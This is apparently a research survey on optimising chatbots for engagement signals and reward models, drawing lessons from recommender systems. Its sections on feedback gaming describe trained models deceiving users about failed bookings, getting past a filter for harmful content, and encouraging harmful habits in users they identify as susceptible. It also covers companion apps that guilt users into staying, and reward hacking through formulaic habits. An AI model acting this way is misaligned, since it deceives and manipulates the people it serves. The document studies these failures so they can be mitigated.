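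For example, suppose that 1% of users are fans, each of whom values a niche item at 99. A user offered two popular items picks one of them 84% of the time and gets an average benefit of 1.86. A fan offered niche items picks one nearly every time, for a benefit of about 99. Offering fans niche items therefore raises overall engagement by less than 0.2 percentage points but raises the average benefit by about 52%. Engagement barely changes because every pick counts the same, however much the user values the item.

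The platform loses some engagement while it finds the fans. Besbes and colleagues' alternative policy starts by offering one item of each type, and stops offering niche items if the user's choices suggest no special taste for them. For a platform that cares almost as much about the future as the present, this policy lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises benefit by 53.4%. The size of the gain depends on the assumption that each fan values a niche item more when fans are rarer. They also ran simulations with other distributions of value, and often found a similarly tiny loss of engagement and large gain in benefit.

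Whether a user replies to a chatbot is also a yes-or-no signal. BlenderBot's ordinary replies already scored close to the maximum, so a far more useful reply could score only slightly higher.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

The best direct comparison between engagement and what users want is *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), an audit of Twitter published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the team also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all of these tweets in random order and were not told to browse as they normally would.

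The table gives the difference between the two sets in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings typically vary. If ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 SD would mean that a random tweet from the engagement ranking was angrier than a random recent one about 63% of the time.

| Rating | Engagement ranking compared with recent tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
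| Anger the author expressed, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Hostility towards the opposing political side | +0.24 SD |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 SD |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 SD |
| Reader's opinion of the opposing side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

Engagement ranking keeps people on Twitter longer, but users only slightly preferred the tweets it chose to the most recent tweets from accounts they followed. For political tweets, they preferred the recent ones. Milli and colleagues could also rule out the explanation that people see angry tweets simply because they follow angry accounts, since the recent tweets came from those same accounts.

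The researchers then built each person a third feed from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person had rated as most wanted. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement feed, but most of the reduction came from dropping tweets by the opposing side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opposing side were about as common as in the engagement feed. Ranking tweets by what people say they want removes much of what annoys them, but not necessarily what is unfair or false.

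The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall, and rating twenty tweets in a survey differs from scrolling past them. The audit also measured reactions right after reading, so it does not show that the ranking had a lasting effect on anyone's views.

### Where engagement does track value

Engagement ranking has done better in other comparisons. Cunningham and colleagues gathered 18 people from industry and academia, including representatives of seven major platforms, to pool what they knew. Several platforms had kept some users on feeds sorted mainly by date for years, and these users spent much less time there and were less likely to keep coming back. In 2020 experiments, date-sorted feeds cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. If coming back reflects people's considered judgement, engagement ranking must give them something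 they value.

Sorting by date didn't improve quality either. It raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. But the normal feeds it was compared with also demoted low-quality sources, so those rules may explain the difference, rather than ranking by engagement.

Large changes in ranking have also had little measurable effect on attitudes, typically shifting measures of well-being or political polarisation by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. This is reassuring about individual users, but the experiments changed only some people's feeds while publishers kept writing for everyone else, so they could not have detected the effect BuzzFeed complained about, in which ranking changes what publishers produce.

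YouTube disputes that bad content is especially engaging. It points out that videos claiming the Earth is flat get far fewer views on average than other videos. That comparison is weak evidence of how a given viewer reacts, but YouTube also has experimental evidence. After it demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time fell by 0.5% within three weeks, then recovered and overtook the comparison group's within about three months.

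In a recent field experiment, a feed that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post extremely often reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before (Northwestern University, 2026). The experiment compared this feed with one ranked by engagement and one ranked by date over two months, covering about 20 million posts.

### Signals beyond engagement

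Most of the improvements platforms report have come from adding other signals to engagement. Facebook, for instance, removed several quality rules for a random group of users, including one against clickbait. After a month, these users were looking at about 0.4% more posts, so a test of the usual one or two weeks would have suggested that clickbait was good for business. After two years, however, they were less active than everyone else.

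Companies would therefore like to optimise long-term retention itself, but few can. Each experiment takes months and needs many users, so a company can test only a handful of rankings. Records of ordinary use are plentiful, but people who comment a lot also differ in other ways from people who don't, so it is hard to tell whether commenting brings them back.

Platforms have found that actions that take more effort tend to predict retention better, so a long comment is usually a better predictor than a short one, and saving a post is a better predictor than seeing it. Pang and colleagues' results with BlenderBot fit this pattern, since people preferred replies selected to draw an answer of at least 20 words over those selected to draw any answer.

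Surveys ask users directly whether, for example, a post was worth their time. Few people answer, so platforms train models to predict everyone else's answers. One platform reported that its predictions correlated with real answers at only about 0.2. But even weak predictions can help. When Facebook included them in its ranking of political posts for 15 days in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%. YouTube similarly counts "valued watchtime", the time people spend on videos that they rate, or would probably rate, four or five stars.

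Negative feedback is also informative, although people rarely give it. Facebook users left about one negative reaction for every 200 positive ones. Yet when the company used the negative reactions to predict what people would dislike, posts scored 3.3% higher on a measure of whether they were worth users' time, and inflammatory viral posts became 8% to 10% less common.

None of these signals measures truth. *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) cites a far-right channel whose latest videos had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes, because its viewers were mostly fans. YouTube accepts that viewers may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and science, it relies on human evaluators to check whether videos are accurate, and trains models to extend their judgements to the rest of the site.

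### From feeds to conversations

Each of these metrics has a rough counterpart in conversations with a chatbot.

| Recommender metric | Conversational counterpart | Behaviour the record predicts | Evidence from conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | user replies at all | teasers, provocation, unfinished answers | Partial. Pang and colleagues saw more controversy and no gain in preference, but did not test for teasers. |
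| Watch time | length of the conversation | more turns, whether or not they help | Partial. Irvine and colleagues lengthened conversations, but did not measure whether users benefited. |
| Watch time on long videos | length of the model's reply | longer replies | Good. Singhal and colleagues found this even with reward models fitted to human preferences. |
| Comments | user writes at length | arguments | Weak. Unfriendly replies rose slightly in Pang and colleagues' test, and controversial ones did not. |
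| Likes | hearts or thumbs-up | replies that please, accurate or not | Good. Han and colleagues got more hearts and lower helpfulness scores. |
| Return visit | use on the next day or month | fewer tricks that users come to resent | Indirect. In Irvine and colleagues' test, avoiding rejected replies did more for retention than prolonging the chat. |
| Survey | rating after the conversation | fewer regretted conversations, but no protection against pleasing errors | None from training. TRACE predicts ratings, but its designers did not train a policy on it. |

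The evidence is best for reply length and hearts, where researchers optimised each signal and then examined the resulting text. The prediction for return visits and surveys comes almost entirely from recommender systems.

### How far does the analogy hold?

A recommender can promote only what someone has already made. Irvine and colleagues' chatbot similarly chose each reply from four candidates. Training a policy also changes the replies themselves. On social media, creators had to adapt the content by guessing what the ranking favoured, and YouTube's creators often guessed wrong. A policy in training gets a score for every reply, so it needs no theory of what the metric rewards. It can also fit each reply to one user, so it could find whatever raises the metric much faster than thousands of publishers did.

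Developers also have more control over a policy than YouTube has over its creators. They can use a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the reference policy, and they can add rewards for accuracy, whereas Facebook could only demote BuzzFeed's posts.

*RLNVR* (Krishnan and Evans, 2025) trains a language model to write social media posts. It lies between the two cases because the model writes the items itself but learns from reactions to what people wrote. Krishnan and Evans collected posts about news articles from the social network Bluesky and scored each by its likes, replies and reposts, relative to what its author usually gets. The model gets a high reward when the embedding of its post is close to that of a successful collected post. Krishnan and Evans report better posts but leave a thorough evaluation to future work, so the project does not yet show whether such a model drifts towards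 outrage as publishers did.

There are also reasons to doubt that outrage would carry over to private chats. Much of the anger on Facebook and Twitter was between users arguing in public with people on the other side. A chatbot's user has no audience and no opponent except the chatbot. The same optimisation pressure may produce flattery or warmth instead, which is closer to what Meta saw when it rewarded hearts. The record is a better guide to the general pattern, that optimisation finds whatever raises the metric most easily, than to which content will do so.

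Conversations also provide feedback that a feed lacks. Someone who gets bad printer advice can write "that didn't work" and explain why, whereas someone who gets a bad video can only leave it or press a button. The model can read the explanation and correct itself in the next reply, but a structural reward counts only another message, just as YouTube's old metric counted another click from the tennis fan. Over many conversations, a policy might also affect what its users want or expect, a possibility that researchers have studied in recommenders too.

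The analogy is weakest for people who leave because they have what they came for. A video site always has another video to offer, so longer sessions can plausibly mean happier viewers. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user without impulses who stays longer has found more items worth watching. In troubleshooting, a longer conversation is worse for the user even when impulse plays no part. If a working printer is worth 10 and each turn subtracts 1, a user who needs one turn gains 9 and a user who needs six gains 4. Rewarding length would therefore be a bigger mistake for an assistant than rewarding watch time was for YouTube, though the comparison with video is much closer for a companion app.

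## Does the policy learn to change the user?

A policy whose reward depends on what users do can increase that reward in two ways. It can suit its replies better to the users it has, or it can change those users so that they behave in ways that score well. Both raise a message count, for example. Whether training favours changing users depends largely on how far into the future it counts rewards.

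### Why looking ahead matters

Suppose a chatbot earns reward when the user keeps writing, and helpful replies earn an average of 0.5 per turn. An opening reply that hints the user can't handle problems like this alone earns only 0.4, because it puts some users off. But the rest come to rely on the chatbot, which raises the average to 0.6 on later turns. A learner that maximizes only immediate reward selects the helpful opening. If it instead maximizes total reward over ten turns, it selects the undermining one, which earns 0.4 + 9 × 0.6 = 5.8 compared with 5 for the helpful one.

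Training usually sets this horizon with the discount factor γ, which shrinks each reward according to how many turns away it is. A learner with γ = 0 considers only the immediate reward. If the conversation in this example could go on forever, the undermining opening would yield the higher total discounted reward for any γ above 0.5.

Much chatbot training scores a single reply to a fixed prompt, so there are no later turns in which the policy could gain reward from having changed the user. The reward can still depend on predicted long-term effects. If a reward model predicts from one reply whether the user will come back next month, a reply that makes people dependent is rewarded immediately.

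### How a short-sighted learner can acquire a longer horizon

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study algorithms that change the data they will later receive. A news recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by making better predictions, by making its users more predictable, or by driving away the users it predicts badly. Driving users away improves its average without changing anyone's mind. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive to change the data *hidden* if it exists but the learner behaves as if it did not.

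Krueger and colleagues built a small game to test when the incentive stays hidden. At each step the learner either cooperates or defects. Defecting adds 0.5 to the current reward, but cooperating adds 1 to the next one. A learner with γ = 0 values only the current reward, so it should always defect, and under ordinary training nearly all did. The researchers then added an outer loop that trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. Many learners then cooperated, although each still learned only from its immediate reward, because those that cooperated earned more over time and were more likely to survive.

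Cooperation also arose without the outer loop. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, ended up cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs, again with γ = 0. It usually repeated its previous action, so it credited cooperation with rewards that its previous cooperation had earned.

In a simulated news recommender, the outer loop made predictions more accurate and also made users' interests and the mix of users shift faster. Krueger and colleagues had built such shifts into the simulation, so the result concerns only how much the outer loop increased them. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, worked in the small game but not in the recommender.

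A company could create an outer loop without meaning to, by training on single replies but keeping whichever version of its model does best in a month-long test of retention. Meta chose between versions of its social chatbot using week-long engagement tests. This kind of selection is far weaker than in the game because there are only a handful of versions to choose from, but it favours the same kind of influence.

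### Recommenders that polarise their users

With a long horizon, a learner can find such strategies directly. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) says that a policy exploits *user tampering* if it makes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced in a world where recommendations do not change users' preferences. This definition excludes influence that is only a side effect.

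In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender shows each user 30 political articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts by clicking on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Each right-wing article shown raises this user's chance of clicking on later left-wing ones, up to 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on field studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation.

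Polarising the user can increase total clicks. If each right-wing article raises the left-wing click rate by a tenth, seven of them would bring it to its maximum. Showing those seven and then 23 left-wing articles would yield about 18 clicks, compared with 12 from showing 30 left-wing articles.

Q-learning found this kind of strategy for both left-wing and right-wing users. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the user's leanings, the second quarter showing mostly articles that opposed them, and the second half showing articles the user now agreed with more strongly. The simulation did not allow it to polarise centrists, so it showed them centrist articles.

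A simple comparison policy earned a similar reward by recommending ten random articles and then sticking with the most successful source. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that safer policies could have done about as well. But ten random articles include about three from the opposing side, so the comparison policy also polarised its users by accident. We therefore can't tell from this result how much reward a policy would lose by not polarising its users.

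One proposed remedy is to judge recommendations by the user's original preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that this would serve people badly if they developed a new interest on their own.

### Putting a price on changed preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users who gradually adapt their preferences to what they expect the system to offer. Some preferences make users' choices more predictable and so easier to satisfy. The researchers trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise engagement over the whole session.

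Carroll and colleagues then valued the items users chose in three ways: by the users' preferences at that moment, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. They used the last of these as a rough stand-in for natural change in preferences. They trained the penalised versions on all three values, weighted equally.

| Recommender | Engagement (current preferences) | By initial preferences | By "natural" preferences |
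|---|---|---|---|
| short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| far-sighted, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by the users' initial preferences. The short-sighted recommender also shifted preferences in the same direction, but by less.

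The penalty largely prevented the shift, but it cut the far-sighted recommender's engagement by 30%, to below that of the ordinary short-sighted one. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but it would matter to a company whose revenue depends on engagement.

Because a real company can't look up its users' preferences, Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from past choices. The model overestimated how well the unpenalised far-sighted recommender's items matched users' initial preferences, giving a value of 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08, but it still ranked the penalised version higher overall. They chose a simulation in which changing users increases the recommender's reward, so these numbers illustrate the incentive and do not estimate how often real systems act on it. Their baseline for natural change is also hard to transfer to chatbots, because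 random replies would not make a conversation.

### Finding the users who reward bad advice

The closest language-model experiment is by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on feedback from simulated users. Another language model played each user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In each cycle, they used the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down examples, and they repeated this until ratings stopped rising.

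Harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles in all four settings:

- When users wanted support for a bad habit such as gambling, the model encouraged it.
- When a booking failed, the model said it had succeeded or talked the user out of the trip.
- When users were unsure about trying something harmful, the model left out the drawbacks.
- When users asked about politics, the model agreed with them, however extreme their views.

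At first, every simulated user could be won over in this way. Williams and colleagues then changed the first setting so that most users gave good ratings only to sound advice. Even when just 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and give the others sound advice.

Being rare gives susceptible users little protection if the policy can identify them. Suppose they rate encouragement at 0.9 and other users rate it at 0.1, while everyone rates sound advice at 0.5. If 2% of users are susceptible and the policy can't tell users apart, encouragement averages 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1, or about 0.12, well below the 0.5 for sound advice. If the prompt reveals who is susceptible, encouragement earns 0.9 from those users and sound advice earns only 0.5, however few of them there are.

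In the main experiment, the prompt revealed which users were susceptible, because notes described them as gullible or overly dependent. The model learned the harmful behaviour even faster when the only clue was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. When conversations opened identically, it had to identify susceptible users during the conversation, and did so less accurately. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others, in a test where half the users were susceptible.

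The way examples were chosen may have given the minority more influence. Only the top 6.25% of conversations counted as thumbs-up, so if the susceptible 2% of users gave the highest ratings, they could have supplied up to a third of the positive examples. Real thumbs ratings also come from a small, unrepresentative group, so this skew may be realistic.

The safeguards did poorly. Mixing in standard safety data, up to 75% of the total, barely reduced the harmful behaviour, though it made the model look better on safety benchmarks. Williams and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but for failed bookings the model stopped claiming success and instead steered people away from booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter missed this subtler deception, even though it had access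 to the failed booking and explicit instructions that hiding errors was deceptive.

Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem either. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model's scores for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity matched the original model's.

However, most of this is not evidence that the model learned to *change* users. Conversations lasted one or two turns, and in the gambling example the model only had to recognise what a user already wanted to hear. Williams and colleagues therefore call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting influence. The advice setting comes closest to tampering, because the model made users more likely to act harmfully and the simulation then had them enjoy the result and give better ratings. Training over up to ten turns was unstable and did not significantly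 increase harm further. The training method may have been too weak for the model to learn to exploit the long-horizon incentive from the recommender simulations, so that incentive remains untested here.

### User ratings in GPT-4o

A deployed model has shown a milder form of feedback gaming. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Tests with a small share of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior seemed off.

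Like the hearts in Meta's chatbot, thumbs ratings are deliberate judgements, not structural signals. The episode is still relevant because these ratings carry more information about quality than any turn count, yet they apparently helped push a model towards flattery. OpenAI changed several things at once, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

### Competing for an audience

Companies may also train models to compete with rival messages for an audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 people with different personalities, who compared two versions of each message. El and Zou then trained the models to imitate the version the majority chose. In one variant, they also trained the models to predict the audience's comments.

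Harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons with the untrained models. The headline result is that disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose 188.6%, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. The same training reduced disinformation in Llama's posts from 7.78% to 5.53%, even though those posts also became more popular.

It is less clear that the falsehoods made the pitches more persuasive. One version of Qwen misrepresented products in 1.43% of its pitches, up from 0.91% before training, but won only 50.08% of comparisons with the untrained model. In the one test with real people, participants preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). Misrepresentation had risen only from 2.28% to 2.60% of that model's pitches, far too little to account for the preference. Training on an audience's choices can evidently make a model less honest even when the dishonesty wins it almost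 no additional comparisons.

### Goodbyes in companion apps

Real users' behaviour is easiest to measure when they try to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six companion apps respond to a goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said it was leaving. The researchers collected 200 replies per app and looked for emotional pressure to stay.

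They found it in 37.4% of replies from five of the apps, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. They found it in none of the replies from the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, so the share across all six is 31%.

To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat with a GPT-4-based companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with one of six fixed replies, and participants could then leave or keep chatting. In a later experiment, other people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

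| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| hints at one more thing to say | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| grabs the user's arm and forbids leaving | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| complains of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| protests that it is too soon | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| pleads that it needs the user | 0.93 | 70.0 |

People who got the hint sent almost 16 times as many further messages as those who got a neutral goodbye (the paper says "up to 14×"). They stayed out of curiosity, and enjoyment did not explain the effect. In a sample of conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, 75.4% of participants repeated that they wanted to leave.

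A reward of one point per further message would strongly favour the hint. At β = 1, it would multiply the odds of the hint over the neutral goodbye by e^3.37, or about 29. Rewarding retention might not correct this, because the hint did not make people more inclined to quit. That comparison makes the hint look somewhat better than it should, since the neutral reply in the later experiment was a curt "Okay. That's all for now."

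The hint worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen, so it doesn't require users to become dependent gradually. It applies only to users who say goodbye, which they did in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three datasets.

### Training, prompts and design

The audit shows what the apps do, but not why. A chatbot may plead with users to stay because it was rewarded for long conversations, because the company instructed it to play a clingy character, or because it imitates romantic fiction. In its published experiments, Chai selected replies to keep users talking, yet its app had the lowest rate of manipulative replies to goodbyes among the five. Chai's system may have changed since 2023, and the apps differ in many other ways, but the ranking does not support the idea that engagement rewards are the main cause.

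Instructions alone can have a large effect. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios, with GPT-4o playing the user and a hidden instruction setting the assistant's main objective. Varying the instructions given to DeepSeek-V3.2 markedly changed its use of manipulative tactics, with no further training.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) measured whether a chatbot's hidden instructions change what real people believe. In the study, 1,035 participants asked a chatbot for everyday advice and rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after. Some participants talked to a version of GPT-4o with a hidden goal, such as making them more dependent on AI or encouraging them to spend money. For others, the hidden goal was benign or there was none.

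Shen and colleagues then applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation to these conversations. The scores did not correlate with how far people's beliefs moved. Language models asked to predict the change directly did better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, but some consistently overestimated it and others underestimated it. A filter that looks for manipulative wording, like the one Williams and colleagues used in training, could therefore let through the replies that change people's minds the most.

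## How can a structural signal be used without being gamed?

A developer can add a structural score to one based on the text, remove the effect of style from the text-based score, penalise tricks as the policy learns them, or optimise the policy less strongly for the structural signal. None of these stops every kind of gaming.

### Sums and floors

TRACE's hybrid ranked 80% of pairs correctly, more than either of its parts, which makes a combined reward look attractive. The simplest way to combine two scores is to add them. Suppose a judge reads the text of each printer reply and gives it a quality score, and another scorer gives it a structural score, both from 0 to 1.

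| Reply | Quality | Structure | Sum | Structure, paid only if quality is at least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right driver, plain | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| right driver, vaguer but friendlier | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | **0.4** |
| wrong advice, ends in a teaser | 0.4 | 0.9 | **1.3** | 0 |

The sum ranks the wrong advice first because it gains 0.6 in structure and loses only 0.5 in quality. With β = 0.1, training on the sum multiplies the odds of the wrong advice over the plain right answer by e (about 2.7), while training with the floor multiplies them by e^−3 (about 0.05).

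A developer could instead give quality more weight. Any weight above 1.2 ranks the plain right answer above this wrong one, but ranking it above a subtler wrong answer with a quality of 0.6 would take a weight above 2. Whatever the weight, a large enough gain in structure offsets some loss of quality.

The floor does not protect quality above 0.7, so the vaguer reply scores higher than the better plain one. The floor also depends entirely on the judge. If the judge gives 0.75 to a confident wrong answer, that answer receives its full structural reward.

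Many "hard constraints" in the literature are also softer than this one, because they apply to the average reply. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the standard method, a weighted sum in which the weight on quality rises while average quality is below the floor. A policy can pass such a floor of 0.7 with 80% of its replies at 0.9 and the rest at 0. In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026), a policy that chose between two candidate answers was trained to maximise a safety score while keeping average helpfulness above −0.6473. Its average helpfulness was −0.6479 on the training data and −0.6287 on new data. This shows that training can hold a score near or above a floor, but because both scores came from learned models, it doesn't show that the floor marks real helpfulness.

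### Do floors work in practice?

The best comparison comes from creative writing. In *RLMR*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B on different combinations of a reward model for writing quality and a checker that passed or failed each text on whether it followed instructions, such as word limits, format and required content.

Their own method ensures that a text that fails the check always scores below its group's average. For example, if three drafts score 19 in total and the one that fails scores 8, it loses 4 points, which leaves it at 4, below the new average of 5.

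| Reward | Writing quality (WritingBench) | Complex instructions (ComplexBench) | Simple instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 6.14 | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| quality only | 7.05 | 68.4% | 80.4% |
| instruction check only | 5.73 | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| average of the two | 7.13 | 73.9% | 84.0% |
| failing texts always lose | 7.34 | 77.8% | 87.1% |
| the same, plus a filter for uninformative groups | 7.93 | 79.0% | 86.7% |

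Training on the check alone made the writing worse, and training on quality alone made the model worse at following instructions. The rule beat the average on all three tests, though the filter accounts for most of its lead in writing quality. The roles in the printer example are reversed here, since the rule protects instruction-following and the policy maximises quality. The experiment therefore supports hard rules in general more than it supports a floor on quality.

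*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) used a rule closer to the printer example. A search agent trained on a sum of rewards collected more points for good behaviour while its accuracy fell. Awarding those points only when the answer was correct stopped this. The rule fails when almost no answers are correct, because the agent then gets almost no reward to learn from.

Adding a structural reward to a content reward can also work if the content reward dominates the sum. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) first trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, an existing dataset whose reward checks only wording and format. The reward reached its maximum of 1.0, while the median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps and 18 after 390. Some answers were little more than the required words, and others were empty section headings.

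The researchers then trained the same model to write documents, with a reward that gave 10% of the weight to following an outline and 90% to the sections, including what each had to cover. This model's answers did not collapse. On AdvancedIF, an outside test of instruction following, it gained 0.9 points, while the IFTrain model lost 1.8. The two datasets also differ in their topics, so the content checks may not explain the whole difference. The content judge's agreement with human annotators was 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

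### Taking style out of the reward

If the text-reading score rewards length, a floor on that score lets padded replies through. *ODIN* (2024) trains a reward model with two outputs that together predict which reply people prefer. Training pushes one output to correlate with length and the other not to, and the developer then discards the length output. The reward's rank correlation with length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while its accuracy at predicting preferences fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. When replies were of similar length, eight student raters preferred those from policies trained with the remaining output.

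Yet the remaining output still clearly favored longer replies. It was right 82.4% of the time when people preferred the longer reply and 45.4% of the time when they preferred the shorter one. People preferred the longer reply in 66% of pairs, so we estimate that it chose the longer one in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for an ordinary reward model. The correlation is probably so much lower because it pools replies to different prompts, whereas these pairs, like training, compare replies to the same prompt.

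Newer reward models can have the opposite fault. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics and found that several recent ones penalised wordy correct answers, sometimes preferring a concise wrong one. To correct this, they average the reward model's internal states for wordy correct answers and for concise ones, take the difference as the "length direction", and subtract it from every new state.

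When the corrected models picked the best of 64 answers, the average correlation with length among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. The same approach failed for sycophancy. The five models preferred a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time, even on questions they could answer correctly, but subtracting a direction for agreement also reduced agreement with users who were right. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that earlier length corrections often improved accuracy on pairs where length misleads and lowered it on pairs where length helps. Its method, which adjusts individual neurons, largely avoided this trade-off.

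A policy responds to any dependence on length that remains in its reward after correction. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), four training runs used the same score with increasing amounts of length correction, and answer length changed by −35%, −4%, +13% and +34%. The fully corrected run also had the highest peak accuracy, so the longer answers were not simply padding.

### When removing one bias strengthens another

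In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a penalty for each token. With the strongest penalty, replies shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty caused none of these changes.

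Under the strongest length penalty, a ten-token hedge such as "I'm not sure, but I think" lowers the reward by 0.8 points, so a policy can avoid that loss by sounding certain. This may explain the policy's confidence better than its drop in accuracy, which could also have happened because short replies leave less room to work out an answer.

Tests on a fixed set of replies cannot reveal such a shift, because the outcome also depends on which replies the reference policy tends to write. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a corrected reward with the same scores on a fixed test can succeed with one reference policy, shift the bias with another, and lower true quality with a third. They recommend training a policy on the corrected reward, or at least using the reward to choose among a policy's samples, and then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy together. None of the 30 published corrections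 they surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than shifted it.

### Penalties written during training

Developers can also watch what the policy learns and penalise tricks as they appear. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, automated this in a system called Dynalize. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent replies, together with their rewards, and looks for bad habits among the high-scoring ones. It can add one penalty at a time to a list. A smaller model checks every reply against the list, and training maximises

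reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

A penalty leaves the list once the sampled replies no longer trigger it.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on two tasks. In counselling, it wrote the next reply in a conversation with a patient, and the reward model predicted psychologists' preferences. In creative writing, it wrote short stories. A language model judged quality on separate benchmarks. The table gives the best score during training and the average over roughly the last 50 of 200 steps.

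| Training | Counselling, best (1–6) | Counselling, end | Stories, best (0–100) | Stories, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| with evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

When training used the reward model alone, the reward kept rising as quality fell. About 60% of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". The habits also spread to the model's private reasoning, which the reward model never scored. In the stories task, the reasoning named the online forum the prompts came from 59% of the time, up from 1%.

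More than 90% of the final counselling replies showed at least one of the 20 habits Dynalize listed, and the average was over four per reply. With penalties, the average was below two. Common habits became rarer but did not disappear, and they could spread until someone identified them. "Okay" spread just as fast under Dynalize until a penalty covered it.

Half of Dynalize's final advantage in counselling comes from one of the benchmark's five criteria, whether replies sound natural or formulaic, which is close to what the penalties target. But Dynalize was also ahead on the other four, by 0.29 points on average. Two further judge models also rated it higher, though no human rated the results.

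Baldo and colleagues also tested whether the tricks would stop working in longer conversations. The policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the reward model scored each one using the earlier conversation as context. It could therefore have marked down repetition, but it did not do so enough. Quality again rose and then fell as the reward kept climbing, while in the run with penalties it stayed high.

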